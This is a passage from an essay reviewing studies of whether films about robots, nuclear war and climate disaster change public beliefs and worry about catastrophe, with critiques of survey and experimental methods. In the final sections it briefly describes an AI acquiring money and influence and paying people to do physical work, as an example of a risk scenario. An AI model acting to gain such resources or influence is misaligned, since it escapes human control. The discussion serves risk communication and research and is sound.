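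People who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E*, three films with sympathetic robots, had slightly less negative attitudes to robots, though each film accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. Even these links are doubtful. Twelve independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, have about a 46 percent chance of producing at least one. Riek and colleagues say they corrected for this, but the probabilities they report are those of an uncorrected test, and none of the three films would pass a corrected one.

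The participants were also an unusual group, since many had bought tickets to a mystery film. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used a representative sample of 1,936 American adults. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed them in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and 1,205 of them again about six months later.

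The first survey included an open question about what came to mind first when people thought of AI. The most common answer was robots, which 554 people mentioned. About one person in ten (203) named something from science fiction, including 35 who mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet and ten who mentioned HAL or *2001*. Only 56 people, or 3 percent, mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world, which suggests that in 2020 few people thought of catastrophe first. This doesn't show that few people know the pattern (premise 2), because many of the Americans surveyed typed a single word. Most of the Budapest students, who had long interviews, brought up science fiction.

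People who watched more science fiction were more likely to name examples of it. On a four-step scale from "less than a few times a month" to "nearly every day", each step up raised the odds of doing so by about a third. (The article prints an odds ratio of 10.02, which must be a misprint, since the coefficient beside it gives 1.32.) But frequent viewers were no more likely than others to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. Watching science fiction seems to have brought films to mind without making people think first of catastrophe.

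Brewer and colleagues also measured support for AI by asking people how far they favoured developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether. They combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly for it), which averaged 2.5 in March. Viewing habits barely predicted how that score changed. By the autumn, someone who watched science fiction nearly every day scored about 0.06 of a point higher than an otherwise similar person who rarely watched it. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.12 lower to 0.24 higher, so the survey rules out a large change in either direction.

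However, it rules this out only for those six months, because it compares people who gave similar answers in March. If thirty years of films had already made a viewer wary of AI, her March score would reflect that, and the comparison would remove the effect. This matters because cultivation is supposed to work over many years. The March scores alone ought to show a long-term effect, and they show no clear link with viewing either. But comparing those scores has a different weakness, because frequent viewers may have differed from other people before they watched anything.

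Science fiction viewing was associated with a change in support among some groups. The table gives the scores that Brewer and colleagues' model predicts for the autumn.

| | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

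Fans who followed the news became more favourable to AI, and fans who talked about technology became much less favourable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news reassured people. Of the 114 news stories they examined from the period, 55 percent presented AI as social progress and 33 percent as a danger that could get out of control. They also suggest that menacing machines are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones. Both explanations are plausible, but there is no record of what fans said in their conversations.

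Many fans presumably both follow technology news and talk about it. For those who do both nearly every day, the two patterns largely cancel out. Among these people, the model predicts that daily science fiction viewers score about 0.2 of a point lower than those who rarely watch it. Together, the combinations of news, talk and viewing explained less than 1 percent of the differences in people's autumn scores. Another survey would have to find the same patterns to make them convincing.

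### Seeing more danger and more benefit

A survey about gene editing suggests one reason why science fiction might have no overall link with support for AI. *Fictional scenarios, real concerns* (Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers collected from a representative sample of 1,600 American adults in the winter of 2016–17. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much attention they paid to science fiction films and television. They also judged how likely gene editing was to bring benefits, such as curing diseases, and to cause harms, such as giving some people too much power over human development.

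People who paid more attention to science fiction expected greater benefits and greater risks. With other differences held constant, those at the top of the attention scale rated the benefits about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than those at the bottom, and the risks about 0.35 points higher. They were no more or less inclined to object that gene editing messes with nature or lets people play God.

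If the same is true of AI, the support score that Brewer and colleagues used would not show it. Joan, the pharmacist, might raise her estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 10 to 12 percent, and also come to think that AI is more likely to cure cancer. Her support for developing AI could then stay the same. A survey that finds no link between science fiction and support is therefore weak evidence against a link between science fiction and belief in catastrophe.

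Eichmeier and colleagues also found a pattern that cultivation theory predicts. Gerbner and his colleagues expected heavy viewing to bring groups with different outlooks closer together, which they called mainstreaming. Conservatives in the survey objected to gene editing more than liberals did, but this gap was about half as wide among people who rated their attention to science fiction at 4 out of 5 as among those at the average of 2.8. Liberals with the higher rating were more critical of gene editing than liberals at the average, and conservatives were less critical. The gaps between religious and non-religious people and between those who defer to scientists and those who don't did not narrow in this way.

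This is some evidence for cultivation, but Eichmeier and colleagues surveyed people only once and acknowledge that such data can't establish cause. Conservatives who enjoy films about clones may have differed from other conservatives before they saw any.

### The selection effect

People's existing attitudes to AI can influence which films they choose to watch. This selection effect can produce a convincing link between viewing and attitudes even if the films don't change them.

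Suppose a town has 300 technology enthusiasts and 700 other people. Among the enthusiasts, 70 percent like robots and 60 percent watch a lot of robot films, compared with 40 percent and 20 percent of the others. Suppose also that films never change anyone's opinion.

| | Heavy viewers | Heavy viewers who like robots | Light viewers | Light viewers who like robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 180 | 126 | 120 | 84 |
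| Others | 140 | 56 | 560 | 224 |
| Whole town | 320 | 182 (57%) | 680 | 308 (45%) |

A survey of the town would find that 57 percent of heavy viewers like robots, compared with 45 percent of light viewers. The whole difference comes from who watches robot films, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the films make people like robots.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If the films frightened some heavy viewers and lowered the share of them who like robots from 57 to 52 percent, heavy viewers would still like robots more than light viewers do. It would then look as if the films had made people friendlier to robots when they had done the opposite. So the correlation Riek and colleagues found doesn't refute the claim that *The Terminator* frightens people.

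Riek and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They think people who enjoy science fiction films are probably already interested in technology and find a future with robots easier to imagine. They also offer another explanation, based on the psychologist Gordon Allport's theory that contact with an unfamiliar group improves people's attitudes to it. On this view, meeting robots on screen works a little like meeting them in person. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so the survey can't distinguish between them.

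Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people who are alike in other ways. Brewer and colleagues controlled for education, income, politics, religious attendance, reliance on technology and deference to scientists, among other things. This is much better than a raw correlation, but it removes only the differences that the study measured, and those measures might miss, for example, a lifelong fascination with machines.

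Besides selection, surveys disagree because "science fiction" covers both *Star Trek* and *The Terminator*, so two people who watch it every day may see very different machines. Researchers also disagree about which films are menacing. Riek and colleagues count *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy who longs for his adoptive mother's love, among the films that portray robots negatively, while Brewer and colleagues use its robots as an example of helpful AI. The surveys also measure different attitudes, and someone who is comfortable with a robot in the kitchen may still want a ban on robots that decide whom to kill.

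### The "killer robots" experiment

An experiment avoids the selection effect by choosing at random who watches a film. Both groups should then contain similar numbers of enthusiasts and sceptics, so a later difference between the groups is likely to come from the film.

Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They used random assignment to test two ways popular culture might enter the debate about these weapons. One was through the label "killer robots", which campaigners prefer, and the other was through priming. To test priming, they had half of the participants say which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, then give their opinion of the weapons. The other half gave their opinion first.

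Young and Carpenter report in their Good Authority article that neither the label nor the earlier film questions made a significant difference overall. This result is evidence against the idea that a mention of *The Terminator* easily sways the public, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 500 people in each half, and opinion fairly evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 6 percentage points. Asking people whether they have seen a film is also a much weaker reminder than showing it to them.

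Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen many science fiction films were more likely to oppose the weapons. They describe this as a strong effect of science fiction on its fans, but they did not randomly assign people to watch the films. People who watch a lot of science fiction may have thought about armed robots more than others, or may have disliked them from the start. The same doubt applies to the link that Riek and colleagues found.

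The better evidence comes from the order of the questions, which was random. The fans opposed the weapons even more strongly when the film questions came first, so being reminded of the films seems to have affected people who had seen many of them. However, this happened only among the most devoted fans, and results from small groups are unreliable. If these fans made up a tenth of the sample, there would be about 50 of them in each half, and the margin of error would be about 20 points. Only a very large difference stands out in a group that small, so one that does is quite likely to be an overestimate.

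When participants explained their opinions in their own words, few mentioned science fiction as a reason to fear leaving such decisions to machines. Most gave moral or tactical objections. That fits Young and Carpenter's view that people dislike the weapons for reasons of their own, although people don't always know what has influenced them.

Four of the five researchers behind the American survey of AI attitudes ran an earlier experiment with pictures, which Brewer and colleagues summarise. Participants read a text presenting AI as either social progress or a danger that might get out of control, and saw pictures of either benign helper robots or menacing fictional machines such as Skynet. Support for AI was lowest among those given the alarming text and menacing pictures, and highest among those given the hopeful text and benign pictures. The effect of a picture depended on the text that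 came with it. A picture of the Terminator may therefore do less to turn readers against AI when it appears above a story about medical scans than above one about a rogue system.

### Showing people a whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films. Of the 56 students in the final sample, 29 watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about journalists who interview a man who claims to have built a time machine. The two groups found the films equally absorbing. The students answered questions immediately afterwards and again online about two weeks later.

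The robot film gave students a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do. Those who saw it scored one point higher than the others on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 points two weeks later, when priming would have faded. This isn't very surprising, though, because one of the questions was whether the student could name several chores that robots could do for elderly people, and the film shows a robot doing such chores.

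Students who saw the robot film were not significantly more willing to use or buy such a robot. Their scores were 0.16 points higher immediately after the film and 0.12 points higher at the second survey. With so few students, the margin of error was about half a point either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. It gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their own principles better, and those students were more willing to use one. They calculate that this chain added about 0.30 of a point. But only the first link was tested by random assignment. Students who already liked the idea of a care robot may have found it easier to say what one was for. And if the chain did add 0.30, the film must also have reduced acceptance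 in other ways by about 0.14, because the total change was only 0.16. Appel and colleagues accept that a clearer idea of a technology might sometimes make people like it less.

The experiment shows that a single film can leave viewers with a lasting idea of what a machine is like, but it doesn't show the effect of a film about a hostile machine such as Skynet. Appel and colleagues say that a film about technology as a dangerous result of human hubris might have more negative results, but they didn't test one. They also found no sign that the students most absorbed in the film changed the most, as narrative transportation would predict, although 56 people are too few to settle that question.

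Appel and colleagues describe two other experiments relevant to how far people carry ideas from fiction into real life. In one, by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet about it. In the other, David Rapp and colleagues gave people stories containing true or false information and later asked them questions about the real world. People used information from fantasy stories in their answers, but less than information from stories with an ordinary setting. Viewers of *The Terminator* may similarly set aside much of what it shows because it is so plainly unreal.

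### Dystopian stories and political violence

The clearest experimental evidence that fiction can shift opinion on a serious subject comes from stories unrelated to AI. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, in which a cruel elite rules and the heroes rebel. Participants read a passage from a novel and watched scenes from its film adaptation. They then rated how justified various actions against an unjust government are, on a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

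The first experiment used 272 adults from an online marketplace for small jobs. One group got *The Hunger Games*, another got the similar series *Divergent*, and a third got nothing. The second and third experiments used about 700 college-age people. In the second, one group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films instead, to check whether any violence would have the same effect. In the third, one group got news reports and footage of the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014, in which police used tear gas and water cannons. The table gives the average answers on armed rebellion from Jones and Paris's online appendix.

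| Experiment | Dystopian story | No story | News of real protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22 (*The Hunger Games*), 24 (*Divergent*) | 13 | – |
| Second | 31 (*The Hunger Games*) | 22 | – |
| Third | 29 (*The Hunger Games*) | 24 | 23 |

In all three experiments, people who were given a dystopian story thought armed rebellion was more justified. They were no more approving of peaceful civil disobedience, which most people already accepted. The *Fast and Furious* scenes did not significantly increase support for violence, so the story's politics seems to have mattered.

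In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe increases of seven to eight percentage points. These are changes in the average position on a slider, not in the share of people who supported violence. The typical person moved from firmly against armed rebellion to slightly less firmly against it.

The third experiment is also weaker than the summary suggests. Jones and Paris stress that fiction moved people more than real news did. But the *Hunger Games* group scored about five points higher on armed rebellion than people who got no story, and that difference was not statistically significant, even on a lenient test that counted only increases. The analyses of the second and third experiments also exclude anyone who skipped any of the five questions about justification, which removed at least a fifth of the *Hunger Games* and no-story groups. Together, the three experiments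 still make a real effect likely, at least in the short term.

Two differences may explain why *The Hunger Games* shifted opinion when a mention of killer robots did not. Jones and Paris gave people much more exposure to the fiction, with a passage to read and scenes to watch. They also asked about something close to the story's lesson, that ordinary people may have to fight an unjust government. *The Terminator* has no equally obvious lesson about autonomous weapons policy. A viewer could conclude that armies should never let computers choose targets, or could simply admire Sarah Connor's courage.

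The political experiments measured moral judgements, not beliefs about what will happen. A student could decide that rebellion against a tyrant would be justified without thinking it any more likely that she will live under one. Premise 3 of the argument about AI films requires a change in belief or worry about real AI, so these experiments support it only by analogy.

Jones and Paris's research bears on the fear that stories of catastrophe make people passive. They found no evidence that dystopian fiction reduced people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. In their pooled data, *The Hunger Games* left people's intention to take part in politics, for instance by signing petitions or volunteering, almost unchanged. But its heroine fights back with some success, and a film in which the machine wins, such as *Colossus*, might be more discouraging.

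### Nobody asked about extinction

The table sets out what each group of researchers measured and which of the four kinds of concern it comes closest to.

| Study | Outcome measured | Nearest kind of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Riek and colleagues | Negative attitudes to robots | Worry |
| Brewer and colleagues | Support for developing, funding or banning AI | Support |
| Eichmeier and colleagues | Likely benefits and harms of gene editing | Belief, but not about AI |
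| Young and Carpenter | Opposition to autonomous weapons | Support |
| Appel and colleagues | Clear idea of care robots and willingness to use one | None |
| Jones and Paris | Justification of political violence | None |

None of these studies included a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or how it ranks against other problems. The closest data come from the 56 Americans who thought of a takeover or the end of the world without prompting. Brewer and colleagues recommend that future research look at specific fears, including the fear that AI could threaten the future of humanity.

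An experiment to fill this gap would randomly assign adults from a representative panel to watch one of three kinds of film at home. One group would see machines trying to destroy humanity, as in *Terminator 2* or *Colossus*. Another would see a friendly machine, as in *Robot and Frank*. The last would see an equally gripping film without any AI. Each group should have at least two films, so that the result does not depend on a single story. The friendly-machine group is needed because any film about AI might make people think about the subject, and a change that appeared in both AI groups would not come from the catastrophe.

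Afterwards, everyone would answer the questions that the pollster asked Joan about belief, worry, priority and support, with the costs of safety tests stated. The extinction question should have versions covering the next ten years, this century and any time at all, to allow for temporal distancing. It should also appear in a list with other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, to make the survey's purpose harder to guess. The list would also help test the availability heuristic, because the researchers could see whether a film mainly raised the estimates for dangers like the ones it shows.

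Researchers would have to survey viewers again after two weeks and after six months to see whether a change in their attitudes to AI lasted. If the change disappeared within days, that would suggest priming. A lasting change would matter more for public opinion, since people rarely vote or write to a legislator right after seeing a film.

The study would need to be large. Suppose that people's estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 2 points, such as Joan's from 10 percent to 12. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

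16 × (20 / 2)² = 1,600

Three groups of that size would total 4,800 people. An experiment with 28 people in each group, about the size of the one with *Robot and Frank*, would have the same chance of detecting an effect only if the film raised estimates by about 15 points. Asking everyone for an estimate a few weeks beforehand could reduce the number of people needed considerably, because the researchers could then measure how much each person's estimate changed. They would also have to include everyone they assigned to a film in the results, even those who stopped watching halfway, because leaving people out would reintroduce selection bias.

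Even this experiment would measure only the effect of one more film, since nearly everyone in the comparison group would already know the story of Skynet. Another viewing might change nothing even if the story changed people's attitudes decades ago. But familiarity doesn't always weaken a story's effect. In the data from Jones and Paris, the *Hunger Games* material affected people who already knew the series at least as much as those who didn't, although the estimate is imprecise.

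Researchers could avoid part of this problem if a major film about an AI catastrophe opened in some countries several months before others. Pollsters could then ask the same questions in both groups of countries before and after the first release. Opinion might also shift for other reasons, such as a real accident with AI, but news of an accident would reach both groups, while the film would at first be showing in only one.

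## What films about nuclear war and climate change did to opinion

Researchers have come closest to such a study with films about other dangers. In 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and in 2004 tens of millions of people around the world went to see *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about abrupt climate change. Social scientists surveyed people before and after each film. Unlike the experiments on robots and rebellion, these surveys dealt with catastrophes that many experts took seriously, and in some of them researchers asked people how likely the catastrophe was.

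### *The Day After*

Nicholas Meyer's *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, shows a nuclear attack on the United States and the aftermath for people in and around Kansas City. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million people and 62 percent of the households that had a television on. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives a lower figure of over 80 million, which is still at least a third of the country.

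People on both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, in which the superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties and rallies around the broadcast. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. The film upset many viewers, and some left the room during the attack scenes, but the telephone hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

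Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Other news had almost no time to affect the answers, but the surveys could detect only an immediate change. Overpeck reports that pollsters at George Washington University, quite possibly in the same study, found no change in support for a freeze. He also cites a poll reported in *Time*, in which people who had watched the film were more supportive of President Reagan's nuclear policies and thought nuclear war less likely.

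Overpeck says that more than half of American adults watched the film. If it had raised support for a freeze by 10 points among them, national support would have risen by at least 5 points, which a poll could have detected. But support had little room to rise, because as many as eight in ten Americans had already told pollsters in 1982 that they favored a freeze.

The drop in the perceived likelihood of war is more surprising. Powell, in a master's thesis on nuclear fears in the 1980s, finds that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when ABC showed the film. If *Time*'s pollsters questioned people some weeks apart, this trend could explain part of the drop. It is still hard to argue that the film convinced Americans a nuclear war was coming.

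Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak suspected that pollsters had asked the wrong questions. For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), they surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They present their findings as contrary to the impression given by reports of the polls. A film could well make people think more about a danger without changing their views on arms control.

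The film's effect over the following months is less clear. Overpeck describes high-school students who talked about it half a year later. One, who was about to vote for the first time, said that the nuclear issue would be a major factor and that the film had something to do with it. Another said that he and his friends had tired of the subject after discussing it for a few days. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) credits the film with "a major role in shaping American public opinion", but the group campaigned hard around the broadcast and is not neutral.

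### Why agreeing about the horror did not settle the policy

A television news programme followed two families who had campaigned on opposite sides. The Levys, who believed in nuclear deterrence, called the film propaganda, while the Bartons, who wanted a nuclear freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people. Both families understood the film's message the same way but still disagreed about whether it was right.

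Reagan's Secretary of State, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after *The Day After* aired. He said the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, that this had been the basis of American policy for decades, and that the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure nobody used them. The film gave supporters of deterrence no reason to disagree with him, because it showed what a nuclear war would do and included little about how to prevent one.

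A film about AI could likewise greatly increase worry without increasing support for any particular law. A viewer who leaves *Terminator 2* frightened of a machine takeover might want governments to stop companies from building more powerful systems, or she might want her own country to build them first, before somebody more careless does.

### Reagan's reaction

Reagan saw the film before the public did, over his chief of staff's objections, according to Craig's article *The Day After* (Military History Now, 2023). Overpeck quotes Reagan's memoirs, where Reagan wrote that the film "left me greatly depressed" and determined to prevent nuclear war. There is no reason to doubt him, and this is good evidence that a film can trouble a powerful person.

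It is less clear whether the film changed Reagan's actions. Craig claims that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and Mental Floss mentions long-standing speculation that the film influenced the treaty.

Overpeck sees no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy. Reagan kept insisting that the United States place new missiles in Europe, because he thought they would push the Soviets to resume negotiations. He also ordered faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned shield against nuclear missiles that he had announced about eight months before the broadcast. Talks on arms limits did not resume for more than a year, and the treaty came four years after the film.

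Reagan also had other reasons to be alarmed that autumn. In September, the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. In early November, Soviet commanders nearly mistook a NATO exercise called Able Archer for the start of a nuclear attack. Craig's claim is about the whole season, so even if he is right, we can't infer from it how much the film contributed. To credit the film with the treaty, a historian would need evidence that Reagan would have acted differently if he had never watched it, not just a record of how he felt.

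### *The Day After Tomorrow*

In Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (May 2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic. A wave floods Manhattan, tornadoes wreck Los Angeles, and within days an ice age sets in across the northern hemisphere. Some climate scientists thought the current could shut down, but none expected the cooling to happen so quickly.

Researchers studied the audience of *The Day After Tomorrow* in three countries. Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs Yale's programme on climate change communication, surveyed Americans and looks back on that work in an essay named after the film. Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned filmgoers in the English city of Norwich for *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), and Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz did the same in six German cities for *Double Impact* (2004).

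| | Leiserowitz | Lowe and colleagues | Reusswig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | National samples of Americans, with extra viewers | 301 filmgoers | 1,118 filmgoers |
| Comparison | Viewers with non-viewers | The same people before and after the film | The same people before and after the film |
| Main weakness | Viewers may have differed beforehand | No group that didn't see the film | No group that didn't see the film |
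| Follow-up | Third survey after four months | Discussions with 11 people after a month | Telephone answers from 101 people after about four weeks |

Leiserowitz found that 83 percent of people who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow* were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. Viewers were also more likely to expect extreme weather, to believe that warming could cause a new ice age, and to support climate policies. They were more likely to say their next car would be fuel-efficient, according to Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate*.

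People who already cared about the climate may have been more likely to see the film, which would create a selection effect. Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political differences, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. How serious it is depends on why people went. In Norwich, only 5 percent of the filmgoers said they had come out of interest in climate or environmental films, while 74 percent had liked the trailer. In Germany, 36 percent gave the climate as one of their reasons.

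Leiserowitz also surveyed the country a week before the film opened, as *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), his original paper, explains. Unfortunately, a survey of that kind can't settle the matter. He says that about 10 percent of Americans saw the film. Suppose that nobody else's opinion changed. If the film caused the whole gap between viewers and non-viewers, 72 percent of the country was concerned beforehand. If it caused none of the gap, the figure was already slightly higher:

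0.10 × 83 + 0.90 × 72 = 73.1 percent

A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could not tell 72 from 73.1.

This also qualifies Leiserowitz's claim that a film can have a social impact "at scale". About 29 million Americans saw this one. If it was responsible for the whole 11-point gap, it made about 3 million more people concerned but moved national opinion by only 1.1 points. Gallup, with a somewhat stricter question, found that the share of Americans highly concerned about global warming rose by 10 points between 2004 and 2006. It had risen by a similar amount between 1997 and 2000, during the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty and before the film came out.

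This calculation leaves out people who heard about the film without seeing it. A column on Big Think argues that the larger influence of such films is on the news, and that *The Day After Tomorrow* brought global warming more coverage than a report by the United Nations' climate panel did. Leiserowitz and Philip Hart found that traffic to climate websites was higher than usual from 10 days before the release until 19 days after. Much of the extra interest therefore came before the film opened.

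### More concern and less belief

The European studies avoid one form of selection by questioning the same people twice. In Norwich, average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 26 percent became more concerned and 12 percent became less concerned. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither, so part of its effect seems to have been a general unease about the environment.

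Yet the Norwich filmgoers also came out thinking they were less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes. Their average answer fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. The drop in Germany was much larger. Before the film, 41.8 percent of the audience called climate change very probable, and afterwards 25.7 percent did. Of the 461 people who gave that answer before the film, fewer than half gave it again afterwards.

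Reusswig and colleagues had expected the film to make viewers think climate change more probable, not less. Most of those who changed their minds moved only from "very" to "rather" probable, and few became outright sceptics. About 80 percent of the audience thought the film exaggerated something scientifically sound. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that viewers had pictured climate change as slow warming in faraway places, and became less sure it would happen after the film showed it as sudden cold in New York.

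If this is right, the German viewers were partly answering a different question the second time, because the questionnaire didn't define climate change and the film could change what they took the term to mean. This would explain some of the difference from the American results, where viewers gave higher estimates for events the film shows. It can't explain all of it, because Leiserowitz says his viewers also became more convinced that climate change was real. Americans may have had vaguer ideas about climate change, which the film could change more easily, or the selection effect may have made the film look more persuasive than it was.

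The same thing could happen to Joan, the pharmacist. When the pollster first calls, she thinks vaguely of all the ways AI might go wrong and says 10 percent. When asked again after watching *Terminator 2*, she thinks of metal skeletons and says 6 percent. She may be just as worried about the other ways AI might go wrong, but the poll would record a fall in belief.

Doubting the film's version of events did not make people passive. In Norwich, fewer than 5 percent said there was no point in doing anything about climate change, and 44 percent said they would try to do more. The German audience became more optimistic that humanity could still hold back climate change. The share who called protective measures expensive but necessary rose from 62 to 71 percent, partly because fewer people thought the measures would be cheap.

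It is less certain that any of this lasted. A month later, participants in the Norwich discussions said their sense of urgency had faded. Several had been recycling more, but some couldn't think of much else to do. One man compared the film to *28 Days Later*, a horror film that had left him wondering for a month how he would protect his family from zombies. In Germany, the estimates had moved back towards their starting point after four weeks but were still below it. These were small groups of volunteers, and Leiserowitz's essay doesn't report the results of his four-month survey, so the evidence on the exact timing is weak.

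### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The two films changed people's feelings and intentions in the direction the filmmakers wanted more readily than they changed estimates of the danger. Outside Leiserowitz's surveys, there is little evidence that either film made people think the catastrophe was more likely, and some evidence that both made people think it was less likely. For premise 3 of the argument about AI films, this means that such films are more likely to increase worry than to raise estimates of the danger. But audiences already knew that the danger in each of the two films was real.

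When *The Day After* aired in 1983, Americans had known about nuclear weapons for 38 years, and many had taken a side. Of the Germans who went to see *The Day After Tomorrow*, 91 percent already thought climate change very or rather probable. Both films could only add to or unsettle what people already believed. When *The Terminator* opened in 1984, hardly anyone had an idea of dangerous AI that didn't come from fiction, and no existing computer could have done what Skynet does.

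That could have made Cameron's film more influential than the other two, because it had no competition. Many of the students in Budapest had got their ideas about AI mainly from science fiction, which is some evidence for this. But it could also have made the film less influential, because people who see no real danger behind the story may treat Skynet like the zombies in *28 Days Later*, as something to think about for a few weeks. A survey of audiences in 1984 could have shown which effect was stronger, and the surveys from 1983 and 2004 are a poor substitute.

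Another difference is that scientists agree more about climate change than experts do about AI risk. Reusswig and colleagues could mark the claims in *The Day After Tomorrow* as true, contested or false, with human-caused warming among the true ones and the sudden freezing among the false. A viewer who wanted to know how much to believe could look it up, although one man in Norwich complained that he couldn't tell where the truth ended and Hollywood began. Nobody could mark *The Terminator* in the same way, because experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from almost nothing to almost certain, and a worried viewer who looks for an answer will find them disagreeing.

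A film about AI released now would be in a position more like that of Emmerich's film. Some of its viewers would use chatbots every day and already have some idea of what AI is like. The film could conflict with that idea, as Emmerich's ice age conflicted with the expectation of slow warming. A realistic film about an AI that quietly acquires money and influence might leave viewers more uneasy and less sure of what they were estimating when a pollster asked about "AI catastrophe".

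A film would also need an enormous audience to affect national opinion by itself. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* sold somewhat under a million cinema tickets. If its effect were as large as the whole gap Leiserowitz found, it would have changed the minds of about 100,000 people worldwide. *The Day After* reached perhaps a hundred times as many viewers in one evening, when the United States had only a few main television channels. Such an audience would be very hard to assemble today.

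Surveys of a single film may understate the combined effect of AI films. Climate disaster was a new subject for Hollywood in 2004, but films have shown machines turning on their makers since the 1960s. An effect too small to measure after one film could add up over dozens. It could just as easily fade after each film, as the urgency did in Norwich, leaving viewers familiar with the plot but no more concerned.

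## Whether likeness to a film makes the risk easier to dismiss

Unlike nuclear war or climate change, dangerous AI first reached many people through films, so a researcher's warning about it may sound to them like a film plot. Campaigners have complained about this for years. Some of their critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Experiments on thousands of people have tested whether it does, but hardly anyone has tested whether likeness to a film makes warnings easier to dismiss.

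### The Terminator at the top of the article

Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute complained to Scientific American that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. The institute explains its objection in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. In a typical article, the headline has Stephen Hawking warning about the rise of robots, and the picture shows an evil-looking robot with a weapon. The institute thinks this combines three mistakes: that a dangerous machine must be conscious, must be evil, and must have a robot's body. A heat-seeking missile is dangerous even though it has no feelings. A highly intelligent system with only an internet connection could make money on the financial markets and pay people to do its physical work.

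Some early coverage was alarmist. When the institute published an open letter about building safety measures into AI, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter remarkably even-handed and attacked CNET and BBC News for their headlines about it. Coverage of AI in general was calmer. In a 2018 thesis, Obozintsev examined a small sample of stories from three major American newspapers and a cable news network and found that most were positive. Both observations could be right, since an editor might use a cheerful picture for a story about medical scans and a picture of the Terminator for one about the institute.

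Other people who explain AI risk for a living share Javorsky's complaint. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor skluug has collected examples. In a 2018 interview, Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists for putting the Terminator on every article. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had done some damage to work on AI risk. She said that people who think of a lone time traveller and robots that loathe humanity will naturally find the subject ridiculous.

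The dismissal Yudkowsky and Piper describe does happen. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". But Yudkowsky and Piper can't tell how the people who laughed at them would have reacted if Cameron had never made *The Terminator*.

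### An argument from resemblance

Written out, the dismissal goes like this:

1. The warning that AI could wipe out humanity resembles *The Terminator*.
2. Somebody made up *The Terminator*.
3. So somebody made up the danger.

A warning's resemblance to a film doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Warnings about nuclear war resemble *The Day After*, which is fiction, but nuclear missiles are real. Screenwriters borrow from both real and imaginary dangers, so we can't tell from a film alone whether a danger is real.

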